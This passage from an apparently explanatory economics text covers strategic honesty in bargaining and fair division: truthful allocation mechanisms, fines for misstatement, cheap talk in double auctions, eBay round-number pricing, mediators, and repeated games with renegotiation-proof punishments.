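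Lies on both sides can cancel out, though. Suppose each player declares that A and B are worth 50 each, and both propose that player 1 take A and player 2 take B. The Nash solution always gives each player at least half of the total value that player declares, so player 1 can never get goods worth more than 50 at player 2's declared values. The best bundle within that limit is A. By the same reasoning, player 2 can do no better than B. The declared values work like prices, both players have the same budget, and the outcome is the one that honesty would have produced. More generally, Sobel (1981) proved in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* that, for the Nash solution and several others, any outcome that a market with equal incomes could produce under the players' true preferences is also an equilibrium outcome when both may distort those preferences. With one good, equal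 incomes buy equal shares. There may also be worse equilibria, and Kıbrıs warns that such manipulation can leave the players with one division when another would be better for both.

### Rules that make honesty safe

The arbitrator could instead look for a *truthful* rule, under which honesty is each player's best choice whatever the other declares. A rule that always splits everything evenly is truthful, because the declarations have no effect. It is harder to design a truthful rule that uses the declarations, because using them can give the players a reason to distort them.

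In *Strategy-proof Allocation of Multiple Items between Two Agents without Payments or Priors*, Guo and Conitzer (2010) first scale each player's values to the same total, as Adjusted Winner does, and use only the relative values of the goods. They can ignore the overall size of a player's values because it cannot affect the player's behaviour under any rule without payments.

They then judge a rule by the share of the highest possible combined payoff that it achieves in the worst case. An even split achieves one half. If each player wants only the good that the other does not, splitting both goods evenly yields a combined payoff of 100 when 200 was possible.

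A better rule tosses a coin to pick one player, who chooses from a fixed menu and leaves the rest to the other. The menu might offer all of A, all of B, or 55 percent of both. The chooser gains nothing by lying, because a lie could only bring them an option they like less, and the other player's statements don't affect the outcome. If player 1 values A at 70 and B at 30, while player 2 values A at 40 and B at 60, player 1 would choose A and player 2 would choose B. Each good therefore goes to the player who values it more, whoever wins the toss. The rule does worse when both players want the same good. If player 1 values A at 90 and B at 10, while player 2 values A at 60 and B at 40, each would choose A. The combined payoff is 130 if player 1 chooses but 70 if player 2 does, because player 2 has no reason to care that A is worth 90 to player 1.

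Guo and Conitzer refine the menu by giving the chooser some artificial currency and raising the price of each good as the chooser buys more of it, so that only someone with a strong preference takes all of one good. For two goods, their rule always secures at least 82.8 percent of the highest combined payoff. Cheung (2016), in *Better Strategyproof Mechanisms without Payments or Prior*, raised this to five sixths and showed that truthful rules that hand out everything can do almost no better. Cheung also found that withholding part of the goods can do slightly better. With many goods, the guarantee of the rising-price rules falls towards one half, while one of Cheung's rules secures about 68 percent for any number of goods.

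No truthful rule can reproduce the Nash solution exactly, so *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) approximates it with a truthful rule that withholds part of the goods. The rule first computes the Nash division from the declarations. It then lets each player keep only a fraction of their bundle and discards the rest. With two players, that fraction equals the other player's share of the total value under the Nash division, measured by the other player's own valuation. In the example of A and B, player 2's share is 60 percent, so player 1 keeps 60 percent of A, worth 42. Player 1's share is 70 percent, so player 2 keeps 70 percent of B, also worth 42.

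If player 1 repeats the earlier lie of declaring 41 and 59, the payoff drops from 42 to about 38. Player 1 still gets a better bundle by lying, but player 2 gets less, so player 1 may keep only 51 percent of that bundle. Each player's final payoff is their true payoff from the Nash division multiplied by the other's declared share. When the player is honest, this is the product that the Nash solution maximizes, so lying cannot raise it.

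The rule sacrifices a lot of value to keep players honest. Cutting both goods in half would have given each player 50. The rule does much better when tastes differ sharply. With values of 95 and 5 against 5 and 95, each player ends up with about 90. Cole and colleagues prove that two equally weighted players always keep at least half of what the Nash division would give them, and that no truthful rule can guarantee more than three quarters. The ten coins are the worst case. Each player's five coins shrink to 2.5, and the rule destroys the other five even though neither player had any reason to lie.

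### Charges and fines

If the players can also make payments in the same units as their payoffs, an arbitrator has other ways to discourage lies. Chatterjee, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1978), in *Paying the Expected Externality for a Price Quote Achieves Bargaining Efficiency*, consider a buyer and a seller who each quote a price. Each receives a payment equal to the benefit their quote is expected to bring the other side, which makes honest quotes worthwhile.

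The same idea works for the coins under the highest-claim rule. A player who declares 10 instead of 1 reduces an honest rival's expected payoff by 27.5, from 52.5 to 25. Suppose players receive a payment of 27.5 only if they declare 1. A low-value player would gain only 5 from the extra coins, so they declare 1 and take the payment. A high-value player gains 50 from the extra coins, so they still declare 10. Nobody has to verify the declarations, but honest high-value players lose the payment just as liars would.

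Under the highest-claim rule, a fine for misstatement deters lying only if it exceeds 5, the amount a low-value player gains by lying. That is much less than the 45 that the two players together gain when all ten coins go to the one who values them at 10 each. The low-value player gains little from lying because they care little about the coins, which is also why the lie is wasteful.

Under the proportional-claims rule, a fine of just over 4.09 is enough to deter lying if nobody may declare more than 10. Without that limit, high-value players would also have a reason to lie. By declaring an enormous value, such a player would gain almost 50 against an honest rival with value 10 and about 9 against one with value 1, so the fine would have to be close to 30. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had language models divide 100 tokens by this rule, with fines of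 0, 80 and 250. They chose 80 as the break-even point for the pair of players whose values were furthest apart, and 250 to make lying clearly unprofitable.

Zaman and colleagues could fine every misstatement because they had assigned the values themselves. An arbitrator who hears only the declarations must learn the true value later, perhaps from an audit or from what the player does with the good, and must still be able to collect the fine at that point. If the arbitrator catches only one lie in ten, deterring a lie that would gain the player 5 requires a fine of more than 50.

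Mistakes raise the figure further. Suppose the arbitrator fines a liar with probability q and an honest player with probability e. Lying then adds only q − e to the chance of a fine, so the fine must exceed

5 / (q − e)

With q at 0.6 and e at 0.2, the required fine is 12.5, and honest players pay it one time in five. If liars are no more likely than honest players to be found guilty on the evidence, no fine is large enough to deter lying.

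## When one conversation can reveal values honestly

Fines and payments make lying cost money, but someone has to collect them. Players can sometimes reveal their values honestly in one conversation without fines or payments. For this to work, eager and reluctant players must rank the available outcomes differently, so that each prefers the outcome meant for them. Economists call this the *sorting condition*.

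A bargain over ten coins alone can't meet this condition, because both types want more coins. It must involve something else, such as a payoff that doesn't depend on the player's value, a second good, or a fact that only the other side knows.

### A fixed payoff if talks fail

Suppose the talks can fail, and a player then gets a fixed payoff of 5 from elsewhere. The player says either "keen" or "not keen". If the player says "keen", the rival gives them four coins for certain. If the player says "not keen", the rival gives them five coins with probability 0.6 and otherwise breaks off the talks.

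| Value per coin | Payoff from "keen" | Payoff from "not keen" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 5 = 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |

A high-value player says "keen" and a low-value player says "not keen". Neither wants to switch, because the risk of a breakdown worries only the high-value player. If the outside payoff were zero, "not keen" would be worth 30 or 3, and both types would say "keen".

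With an outside payoff of d, a player with value v says "keen" if 4v is at least 3v + 0.4d, or equivalently if v is at least 0.4d. The messages therefore distinguish players with a value of 1 from those with a value of 10 if d is between 2.5 and 25. Outside that range, both types send the same message, which is "keen" only when d is below 2.5.

The eager player ends up with more coins on average, four against three, and honest talk can never do the reverse. Let X be the expected coins and B the expected outside payoff after each message. Honesty requires

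10 · X(keen) + B(keen) ≥ 10 · X(not keen) + B(not keen)

X(not keen) + B(not keen) ≥ X(keen) + B(keen)

Adding the two lines cancels B and leaves 9 · X(keen) ≥ 9 · X(not keen).

This argument covers only the speaker's side. The example assumes a rival who responds to reluctance with a better offer and sometimes walks out, but a selfish rival under the proportional rule would just ask for all ten coins. In a full equilibrium, the rival must have a reason to respond the way the example assumes.

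### Two sides naming prices

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, found such reasons in trade between a buyer and a seller who both influence the price. Their result is easier to follow if we first look at how such trade works when the two don't talk beforehand.

In a *double auction*, the buyer names a bid and the seller names an asking price, each without seeing the other's. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise nothing happens. Let the buyer's value and the seller's cost each be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, independently of each other. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, as Sopher and Sopher (2012), in *An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete Information*, set it out, both prices follow straight lines:

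bid = ⅔ × value + 8.33

ask = ⅔ × cost + 25

A seller who raises her ask by a dollar gets 50 cents more on every sale she still makes, but loses the sales where the bid barely met her old ask. Bids are spread evenly up to 75, so for a seller with cost c and ask p, the gain and loss balance when (75 − p)/2 = p − c. Solving for p gives her line, and the same method gives the buyer's.

With these lines, trade takes place only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. A buyer with value 80 bids 61.67. He trades with a seller whose cost is 40, because she asks for 51.67, but not with one whose cost is 60, because she asks for 65. The second pair misses a gain of 20.

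The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that some waste of this kind is unavoidable. If values are evenly spread and trade takes place whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, a buyer with value v buys with probability v/100. His expected payoff must rise with v at that same rate, since a buyer with a slightly higher value can always copy him and keep the extra value whenever he buys. A buyer with value v must then expect at least v²/200, which averages 16.67 over all values. By the same argument, the seller must also expect at least 16.67 on average. But trade creates an average of only 16.67 in total, so an outsider would have to contribute at least another 16.67.

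By the revelation principle, this limit holds for every possible conversation before bargaining. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* explains that every equilibrium is still inefficient and that the straight-line equilibrium is the most efficient. In experiments, however, people sometimes do better than any equilibrium allows.

The theorem depends on the seller owning the whole good at the start. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer showed in 1987 that two parties who each own half can reach an efficient outcome if they can pay one another. Someone who might either buy or sell is less sure whether to overstate or understate the good's value. The ten-coin players also have equal claims, but they have no money to pay one another.

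### "Keen" and "not keen"

If the straight-line equilibrium is already the best on average, talk can matter only by changing who trades and at what price. In models that follow Farrell and Gibbons, the parties use talk to trade off the price against the chance of a deal. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) assumes the same of online sellers.

In an example with the same values and costs, both sides can be willing to do this. The buyer and seller first say "keen" or "not keen" at the same time, then hold the double auction. Buyers with values above 77.7 and sellers with costs below 22.3 say "keen".

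| Buyer | Seller | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Keen | Keen | Both name 50 and trade |
| Keen | Not keen | They trade if the value exceeds the cost by at least 19.4, at a price between 65.7 and 80.6 |
| Not keen | Keen | They trade on the same condition, at a price between 19.4 and 34.3 |
| Not keen | Not keen | The buyer bids 0, the seller asks for 100, and there is no trade |

When only one side is keen, both again set their offers by linear rules, but the constants change because each has learned something about the other. A keen buyer bids two thirds of his value plus 13.9. A reluctant seller asks for two thirds of her cost plus 26.9, but never less than 65.7, the lowest bid a keen buyer would make.

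The buyer at the cutoff of 77.7 is indifferent between saying "keen" and "not keen". If he says "keen", he has a 22 percent chance of paying 50 and a 36 percent chance of paying 65.7. If he says "not keen", he has only a 22 percent chance of trading, because the seller must be keen, but he pays just 30.6 on average when he does. Either way he expects to gain 10.5. A buyer with a higher value cares more about the extra chance of a deal and says "keen", while one with a lower value says "not keen" to get the lower price.

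Two reluctant traders have no reason to change prices that rule out a deal. If the seller asks for 100, the buyer can't gain by bidding more, and if the buyer bids 0, the seller can't gain by asking for less. This self-fulfilling failure serves the same purpose as the rival's walkout in the coin example, and nobody outside the deal has to pay the traders for walking away.

Buyers with values between 19 and 63 do better in this equilibrium than when both sides stay silent and use the straight-line strategies, under which buyers with values below 25 never trade. Buyers with values above 63 do worse. Likewise, sellers with costs between 37 and 81 gain, and those with costs below 37 lose. Together the two sides earn 13.0 on average instead of 14.1, or 78 percent of the possible gains instead of 84.

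The weak point is the last row of the table, where a buyer with value 70 and a seller with cost 30 may both say "not keen" and walk away from a gain of 40. Such failures destroy 17 percent of all possible gains. Both traders would then like to start again, but if they expected a second chance, they would lose little by saying "not keen" the first time. The equilibrium therefore holds only if talks cannot resume after they break off.

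Matthews and Postlewaite (1989), in *Pre-play communication in two-person sealed-bid double auctions*, studied how far talk enlarges the set of equilibria. The set grows because two traders who have told each other their values can carry out almost any plan. They both name the price it prescribes, or the buyer names 0 and the seller names 100 if it prescribes no deal, and neither gains by naming a different price. It is harder to find a plan under which both are willing to reveal their values honestly, and no such plan can exceed the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit. The larger set also makes it harder to predict what actual traders will do.

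All of this is consistent with Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's theorem that talk is useless when the seller alone sets the price of one good. A buyer in their game has no reason to reject a price below his value, so mutual pessimism can't prevent a deal that both would accept. A message that lowers the price therefore carries no offsetting risk, and every buyer who might benefit sends it. In the double auction, trade happens only if the buyer's bid is at least the seller's ask, and talk can determine whether the two sides expect that to happen.

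Talk can also affect whether a sale takes place. In Yan (2026), *Pre-auction strategic communication*, bidders send a seller private messages about their valuations before she decides whether to hold a sale or take an outside option. If a bidder sounds too reluctant, the seller may take the outside option, and this risk makes it possible for bidders to reveal whether their values lie above a threshold.

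### Round numbers on eBay

A seller who lists an old camera at $200 rather than $198 may be telling buyers how eager she is to sell. Backus, Blake and Tadelis tested this on eBay, where buyers can make an offer below the listed price. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 percent lower than comparable items with precise prices, but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell.

Those figures can support honest sorting, though only for some sellers. Take the middle of both ranges and assume that sale prices fall as much as offers do. If a precise price leads to a sale at $100, a round one leads to a sale at $90 but makes it 20 percent more likely. A seller who can get r for the camera elsewhere then prefers the round number if

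1.2 × (90 − r) > 100 − r

This holds if r is below $40. The cutoff drops to $8 if offers are 12 percent lower and sales are only 15 percent more likely, and rises to $60 at the favourable ends of the two estimated ranges.

A 2016 draft by Backus and colleagues describes data on 10.5 million listings of collectibles priced between $50 and $550. The researchers looked for three things that a theory of honest signals requires: sellers who use round numbers are more willing to deal, buyers believe that they are, and neither kind of seller would gain by copying the other.

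Nobody can observe the sellers' reservation prices directly, so the evidence on them comes from what they did next. Sellers with round prices were more likely to accept a given offer, and if they declined, their counter-offers were less aggressive. Buyers were also more likely to look into these sellers' listings.

Round-priced items might just be worse in ways that buyers can see and researchers can't. To check, the researchers used British listings that also appeared on the American site, where eBay converted the price into dollars, so a round price in pounds became a precise-looking price in dollars. American and British buyers saw the same item, but only the British saw the round number. Roundness still had an effect in this comparison.

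This is strong evidence that the signal works, but the size of the trade-off is less certain. An earlier draft, *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation* (2015), reported offers 5 to 8 percent lower and sales only 3 to 5 percent more likely. On those figures, the extra chance of a sale would not compensate any seller for the lower price. The signal would make sense only for sellers in a hurry, because offers also came 6 to 11 days sooner.

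### Rankings across goods

Two groups that share a telescope may want different nights as well as different numbers of nights. If one mainly studies objects visible in winter and the other mainly studies objects visible in summer, each can say so honestly, because lying would get it nights in the season it values less.

Suppose the players divide ten units of good A and ten of good B instead of ten coins. Each player values one good at 10 per unit and the other at 1, and is equally likely to prefer either good. An arbitrator asks both players which good they prefer. If they name different goods, each gets all of the good they named. If they name the same good, the arbitrator splits both goods evenly.

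| | Rival prefers the other good | Rival prefers the same good | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ranking | 100 | 55 | 77.5 |
| False ranking | 55 | 10 | 32.5 |

Without any information, an even split would give each player 55, so honest talk adds 22.5 per player. The equal-shares proof doesn't apply, because claiming more of A now also means claiming less of B.

Players can even reveal how strongly they prefer A to B. Suppose there are ten units of each good and both players are known to prefer A, but one type values each unit of A at 10 and each unit of B at 1, while another values them at 10 and 9. Each player says "strong" or "mild". If the answers differ, the player who said "mild" gets all of B and one unit of A, and the other player gets the other nine. If they agree, both goods are split evenly. Both types do better by answering honestly, whatever the rival says. A strong player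 who lies gets 20 instead of 55 if the rival says "strong", and 55 instead of 90 if the rival says "mild". A mild player who lies gets 95 instead of 100 in the first case, and 90 instead of 95 in the second.

The conversation doesn't reveal how much a player cares about the goods overall, and neither does any other rule without payments. A player who says "I prefer A" is credible because saying so gives something up. Saying "I need everything more than you do" isn't credible because it involves no such sacrifice.

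Even a credible ranking doesn't change the outcome if the players can still ask for everything. If the proportional rule applies to each good separately, each player gains by asking for ten units of A and ten of B, whatever either has said, so both goods are split evenly and each player gets 55. The arbitrator made a difference because the players had given up the power to make requests.

A limit on requests would do nearly as well without any conversation. If each player may ask for ten units in total, both will ask for ten of their favourite. Players with different favourites get 100 each, and players with the same favourite get 50 each while the other good goes to waste. The average is 75, which is 2.5 less than under the arbitrator.

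When the seller asks the questions, honest answers may help her at the buyer's expense. In another of Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's examples, a seller has two goods and one of two possible sets of costs. One type of buyer values the first good at $492 and the second at $330. When the second good's cost is high, she would normally charge him $798 for both. She also offers the second good alone for $306 to attract a different type of buyer, and he would take that offer instead if the price for both were any higher.

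If she first asks which good he values more, he says the first. She can then drop the $306 offer and charge him $822 for the pair, which is all it is worth to him. He still tells the truth because he doesn't know her costs. If her costs are the other set, she charges $756 and he gains $66, so his average gain is $33. If he claimed to prefer the second good, she would offer him only that good and he would gain $24.

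Across all types, the seller's expected profit rises from $335 to $339, and the buyer's expected surplus falls from $15 to $11. The buyer would be better off if he could refuse to answer. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser reply that the seller can announce that she will take silence to mean he prefers the first good. Farrell and Rabin had already questioned this sort of equilibrium with an example in which Sally would earn more if the firm hired her before learning what she knows. She reveals it only because the firm insists on treating every possible remark, even "I refuse to tell you", as an answer. They consider that logically consistent but implausible, and their objection seems to apply equally here, since no type of buyer would lose if all of them kept quiet.

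### When the other side knows what a good is worth

With interdependent values, a speaker may not know which outcome to hope for, which can make honesty easier. The extreme case is a game in Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk*. Two players each hold a private 0 or 1, and each earns a payoff of 1 for guessing the other's number. Without talking, each guesses correctly half the time. If they talk, both can tell the truth and always guess correctly, since helping the other doesn't lower either player's own payoff.

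Honest talk about values is harder to sustain in trade. In Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's example, a dealer has one car, either red or blue, that costs her $30. She must disclose its colour before selling it, but the buyer may speak first. Half of all buyers are sticklers, who want only one colour, and half are enthusiasts, who like both. Within each group, the two colours are equally popular.

| Buyer | Value of the car in the preferred colour | Value in the other colour |
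|---|---|---|
| Stickler | $40 | $0 |
| Enthusiast | $48 | $46 |

If the buyer says nothing, the dealer charges $46. She sells to every enthusiast and no stickler, and expects a profit of $8. At $40, she would also sell to the half of the sticklers who like the car's colour, but her expected profit would fall to $7.50.

Now suppose the buyer first says which colour he prefers. If it matches the car, the dealer knows that even a stickler would pay $40. She charges that much, which earns her $10 for certain, because charging $48 would earn her only $9 on average. If the colour doesn't match, she can't profitably sell to a stickler, so she goes back to charging $46. Her expected profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's expected surplus rises from $0.50 to $2.

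The buyer has to state his preference before he knows the car's colour, so that he can't tailor his claim to the car on offer. An enthusiast who had already seen a red car would always claim to prefer red, hoping to pay $40. The dealer wouldn't believe him and would charge $46 again.

Even so, the buyer in this example expects to gain as much from lying as from telling the truth. An enthusiast who truthfully says "red" gains $8 if the car is red and nothing if it is blue. If he falsely says "blue", he gains $2 on a red car and $6 on a blue one. Both average $4. A stickler gains nothing whatever he says. Even a slight preference for lying could therefore make a buyer dishonest. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser show that trade with interdependent values of this kind is equivalent to trade in several goods, with the red car and the blue car as separate goods. "I prefer red" is then another ranking,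 although the buyer has less reason to be truthful than the players who divided A and B.

### Longer talks and mediators

Extra rounds of conversation can be useful even if they contain no new facts. In the coin example, the talks had to continue with probability 0.6. Two players who don't trust each other can arrange this by each naming a number from 1 to 5 at the same moment, adding the two, and continuing if the remainder after division by 5 is 0, 1 or 2. As long as one of them picks at random, the other can't change that probability.

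According to Arieli and colleagues, Krishna and Morgan found that additional rounds can benefit both sides in Crawford and Sobel's sender-and-receiver model. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's traders must take turns, so they can't create a joint coin toss by sending messages at the same time, as Krishna and Morgan's two sides do. Still, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser construct a case in which the seller earns more over several rounds than in any one-round equilibrium without random choices.

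Talk in both directions raises a further problem. Fey, Kim and Rothenberg (2007), in *Pre-play Communication in Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, trace it to limits on what people can do after talking. In a simple case of their model, two towns share a river, and each wants its own spending on clean water plus half its neighbour's to reach a target that only it knows. If spending could take any value, even a negative one, each town could safely be honest, because it could adjust its own spending to offset whatever the other did.

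With targets of 20 and 80, however, the first town would have to spend −26.7 and the second 93.3. If the first can't spend a negative amount, it ends up with more clean water than it wanted, so it would rather overstate its target to make its neighbour spend less. Fey and colleagues find that when one side's effort replaces the other's, a ban on negative actions rules out full honesty and can rule out any informative talk.

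A mediator can control what each side hears, which even a long conversation can't do. Whether this helps depends on the choices available after the communication. Arieli and colleagues prove that when an informed sender faces a receiver with two possible actions, a mediator can't give either of them more than they could get by talking directly. They also construct a game with three actions in which both do better with a mediator.

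Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, ask when a mediator can get honest reports from several players who then each act. One of their motivating cases is RealPage, whose software combined private data from competing landlords and recommended rents. In their model, each firm reports to the mediator, receives a private recommendation and sets its price. A firm's report affects how high its rivals' prices are on average and how much it can learn about them from its recommendation.

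A firm values what it learns equally whatever its true type, much as both coin players valued the outside payoff of 5 equally. The mediator can therefore compensate a firm with information. A firm that reports weak demand faces lower prices from its rivals, which hurts it, but it sometimes learns that they have reported weak demand too. A firm with strong demand would rather have the higher prices than this information.

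This works only if the weakest possible demand is far enough below average, since otherwise no firm would accept the lower prices in exchange for the information. It never works when the firms' private information is about their costs. A high-cost firm wants to charge more but gains less from its rivals' high prices, because it earns a smaller margin on each extra sale. The rival prices that would make it report its cost honestly therefore conflict with the prices the firms would choose.

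Dai and Merotto show that public cheap talk conveys no information when demand is private and prices are above cost, even in some markets where a mediator could induce honest reports. A firm that speaks in public can influence its rivals' prices, but it hears their announcements whatever it says, so access to their information can't reward it for honesty.

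## Repeated splits in which values come to light afterwards

A low-value player who lies in a single split never faces the rival again. Suppose the two instead divide ten new coins in every round, with no known last round. Each player draws a new value of 1 or 10 every round, and both learn the other's value afterwards. In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues also reveal both players' private information and requests before the next round starts.

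The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. If δ is 0.8, a payoff of 10 in the next round counts as 8 now. A low δ may mean that the player is impatient or that the two players are unlikely to meet again.

### The honest rule

Suppose both players always state their true values. If the values differ, the player with value 10 asks for all ten coins and the player with value 1 asks for none. If the values are equal, both ask for ten and get five each. Each player then averages 38.75 a round, compared with 27.5 from greedy play.

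As under the mediator's plan, only a low-value player has a reason to cheat. That player has these options:

| Rival's value | Payoff from following the rule | Payoff from claiming 10 and asking for ten | Payoff from admitting 1 but asking for ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

A player who lies gains exactly 5, whichever type the rival is. A player who sends an honest message and then makes a greedy request also gains 5 against a high-value rival, but gains nothing against a low-value rival, because both players already ask for 10 under the rule.

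That is why the rule has the players ask for ten rather than five in a tie. The shares are the same either way, but if both asked for five, a high-value player would be tempted to ask for ten instead and gain 16.7.

### How patient the players must be

Suppose that any breach brings greedy play for ever. The cheat gains 5 now and loses 11.25 in every later round. The later rounds have a total weight of δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ), so honesty holds if

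11.25 · δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 5

which means that δ must be at least 5/(5 + 11.25) = 4/13, or about 0.31. If δ is just the chance of another round, a 31 percent chance of meeting again is enough. With requests of five in a tie, the figure would be about 0.60.

A shorter punishment requires more patience. If the players return to honesty after one greedy round, the condition is 11.25δ ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 0.44. With two greedy rounds, δ must be at least 0.33. Neither player can gain by ending the punishment alone, because asking for ten is the best reply to a rival who also asks for ten.

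These thresholds are low because a player who cheats gains coins worth 1 each but puts at risk a future in which coins will often be worth 10.

Repetition deters both lies and greedy requests, because a player caught doing either loses the same future gains from cooperation. Combining the two doesn't help, since no mixture of lying and overasking gains more than 5 in a round. But deterrence works only if the rival can detect both. A greedy request is visible at once, while a lie is discovered only when the values are revealed. If the values were never revealed, the players would need some other check, such as a claim quota.

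### A known last round

Now suppose the players know that they will meet exactly 100 times. In round 100 there are no later rounds in which to punish a breach, so both ask for ten coins whatever they have said. Since they will do this in any case, neither can punish a breach in round 99, and both ask for ten then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* makes the same argument about a chain store that faces new competitors in 20 towns, one after another. The store would like to scare off later competitors by fighting the early ones, but everyone knows it won't fight in the last town. Fighting in the 19th town would therefore deter no one, so the store won't fight there either, and the same holds for each town before it.

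This argument, called *backward induction*, works only if each player is certain that the other is selfish. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), Kreps and Wilson found that a small doubt about the store's payoffs is enough to make reputation matter again.

In the coin example, suppose there are two rounds with equal weight, and some players are principled, meaning that they follow the honest rule even in the last round unless the rival has already broken it. A selfish player who still has a principled rival's trust in the last round can claim 10 and expect 41.25, because a low-value rival will step aside. Without that trust, the selfish player expects 27.5. A selfish player who breaks the rule in the first round therefore gains 5 but, if the rival is principled, loses 13.75 in the last round. Selfish players are honest in the first round if they think there is at least a 36 percent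 chance that the rival is principled.

### False alarms

So far a breach always comes to light and an honest player never looks guilty. Suppose instead that the evidence after a round points to a breach with probability q if someone has lied and with probability e if nobody has. If the players respond to such evidence with greedy play for ever, the prospect of continued honesty is worth

11.25 / (1 − δ(1 − e))

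more than greedy play. A lie raises the chance of losing it by q − e, so honesty requires that δ(q − e) times this amount be at least 5. With q at 0.6 and e at 0.2, δ must be at least 0.59 instead of 0.31.

The larger problem is that false alarms end cooperation between honest players, after five rounds on average. With δ at 0.9, each player then gains an average of only 4.0 a round over greedy play, compared with 11.25 if the evidence were perfect. If each alarm instead led to only two rounds of greedy play, the gain would be 8.4, but this deters lying only if δ is at least 0.80. A single round would not deter lying however patient the players were.

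Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, modelled price-fixing firms that can see one another's sales but not one another's prices, as in the lysine and vitamin cartels. They found that punishing all firms equally couldn't sustain any collusion, but having firms that sold more than their quota compensate those that sold less could. A false alarm then costs the group much less, because the money stays within the group instead of being lost.

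Noise also limits what a speaker can gain from a good record. In *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, Best and Quigley (2016) studied a long-lived sender who faces a series of short-lived receivers, with only a noisy signal of the truth after each round. The sender can do as well as one who commits to a strategy in advance only if the best strategy to commit to is honest. Reputation alone doesn't let a sender commit to a mixture of truth and lies.

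### Bad luck and impatience

A player might draw 1 five times in a row against a rival who draws 10 every time, and get nothing in any of those rounds. If the draws are independent, this shouldn't matter to a selfish player, because the next round and the comparison between 5 now and 11.25 in each later round are the same as they were at the start.

The rule is in more danger if the player starts to doubt that the draws are fair. Let p be the chance the player sees of drawing 10 in any later round, while the rival's chance stays at one half. The honest rule then beats greedy play by

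27.5p − 2.5

a round. At p = 1/2 this is the familiar 11.25. At p = 1/4 it is 4.4, and δ must be at least 0.53. Below p = 1/11, the player is better off with greedy play and no amount of patience helps.

The rival could make up for a bad run by giving way in later ties. *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (2001) describes a similar arrangement among firms. Firms with high costs give up sales in one period, and the cartel later favours them by shifting sales to them from firms with equal costs, which wastes nothing. With finitely many cost levels, firms that are patient enough can earn as much as if they all knew one another's costs. The coin players could likewise give all ten coins in a low-value tie to whoever last stepped aside. But the other player would then gain 10 instead of 5 by lying to a low-value rival, so the players would also have to be more patient.

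When the players differ in patience, each one's δ must pass the test. A patient player can sometimes help an impatient one to pass by making concessions. Suppose that when the impatient player has value 1 and the rival has value 10, the impatient player may ask for three coins instead of none, and the rival asks for seven. A lie now gains the impatient player 3.5 on average, and the rule is worth 12 a round more to them than greedy play, so the δ they need falls from 0.31 to 0.23. The rival gives up coins worth 10 each, which cuts their own gain over greedy play from 11.25 a round to 3.75. The rival's δ must now be at least 0.65, because a high-value player who should ask for only seven coins is tempted to ask for ten.

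### Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

Greedy play after a breach hurts the victim as much as the cheat. Both would gain 11.25 a round by agreeing to forget the breach, and players who can talk can easily reach that agreement. But a player who expects to be forgiven has little reason to be honest.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study this problem with an expert and a decision-maker, such as a senior official and a minister who cannot replace her. Each round brings a new question to which only the official knows the answer. If both are patient, there is an equilibrium in which the minister trusts the official until she lies and then ignores her for ever, but neither would want this threat carried out.

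They therefore use a stricter test, Farrell and Maskin's *weak renegotiation-proofness*. A plan passes if none of the situations it can lead to is better for both sides than another. A punishment must then leave the minister at least as well off as before the lie, while leaving the official worse off however she responds. Their main theorem is that, however patient the two sides are, the minister's payoff always stays some fixed distance below what he would get from honest advice that he used entirely for his own benefit. The theorem assumes that the two sides sometimes disagree and that the minister has a different best action for each answer.

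In their simplest example, the answer to each question is "no" with probability 2/3. The minister gets 1 for acting on the right answer, and the official gets 1 whenever he acts on "yes". If the minister ignores the official and always chooses "no", he gets 2/3 on average. If she is honest and he always follows her advice, he gets 1. Under a renegotiation-proof plan, he can approach 5/6 but not reach it.

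Near that limit, the official is honest, and the minister follows her advice three times in four and otherwise chooses "yes" whatever she says. She gets about 1/2. If she lies, he follows her advice only half the time and otherwise chooses "no". He still gets 5/6 as long as she goes back to being honest, so he has no wish to stop punishing her. She can't get more than 1/2 during the punishment, even by saying "yes" every time. To get more than 5/6, he would have to follow her advice more often while punishing her, and then she would gain by lying.

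So the official will be honest only if the minister sometimes gives her what she wants. This main result still holds if they can observe only the truth, the message and the action in each round, rather than each other's whole strategy. It can fail if the minister can punish the official without making himself worse off.

The theorem doesn't cover the coin game, in which both players have private information and both make requests. The honest rule is already a compromise, since each player yields when the coins matter less to them, but it needs a better punishment than greedy play. A one-round punishment could have the cheat ask for nothing if their value is 1 and for ten coins if it is 10, while the victim asks for ten whatever their value. The victim then expects 41.25, more than the 38.75 from honesty, and so won't agree to cancel the punishment. The cheat expects 25, which is 13.75 less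 than from honesty. If refusing the punishment restarts it, honesty and acceptance both require δ to be at least 5/13.75, or about 0.36.

This plan passes the weak test, which compares only the situations that the plan can produce. The players might still think of another arrangement that both prefer to the punishment. Kivinen and Kuzmics acknowledge that the test may be too lenient, but theorists disagree about how to strengthen it.

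### Greedy play remains possible

Repetition makes honesty possible but doesn't rule out babbling. Two players who expect each other to be greedy in every round will be greedy in every round, however high δ is, because one who steps aside loses five coins and gets nothing back.

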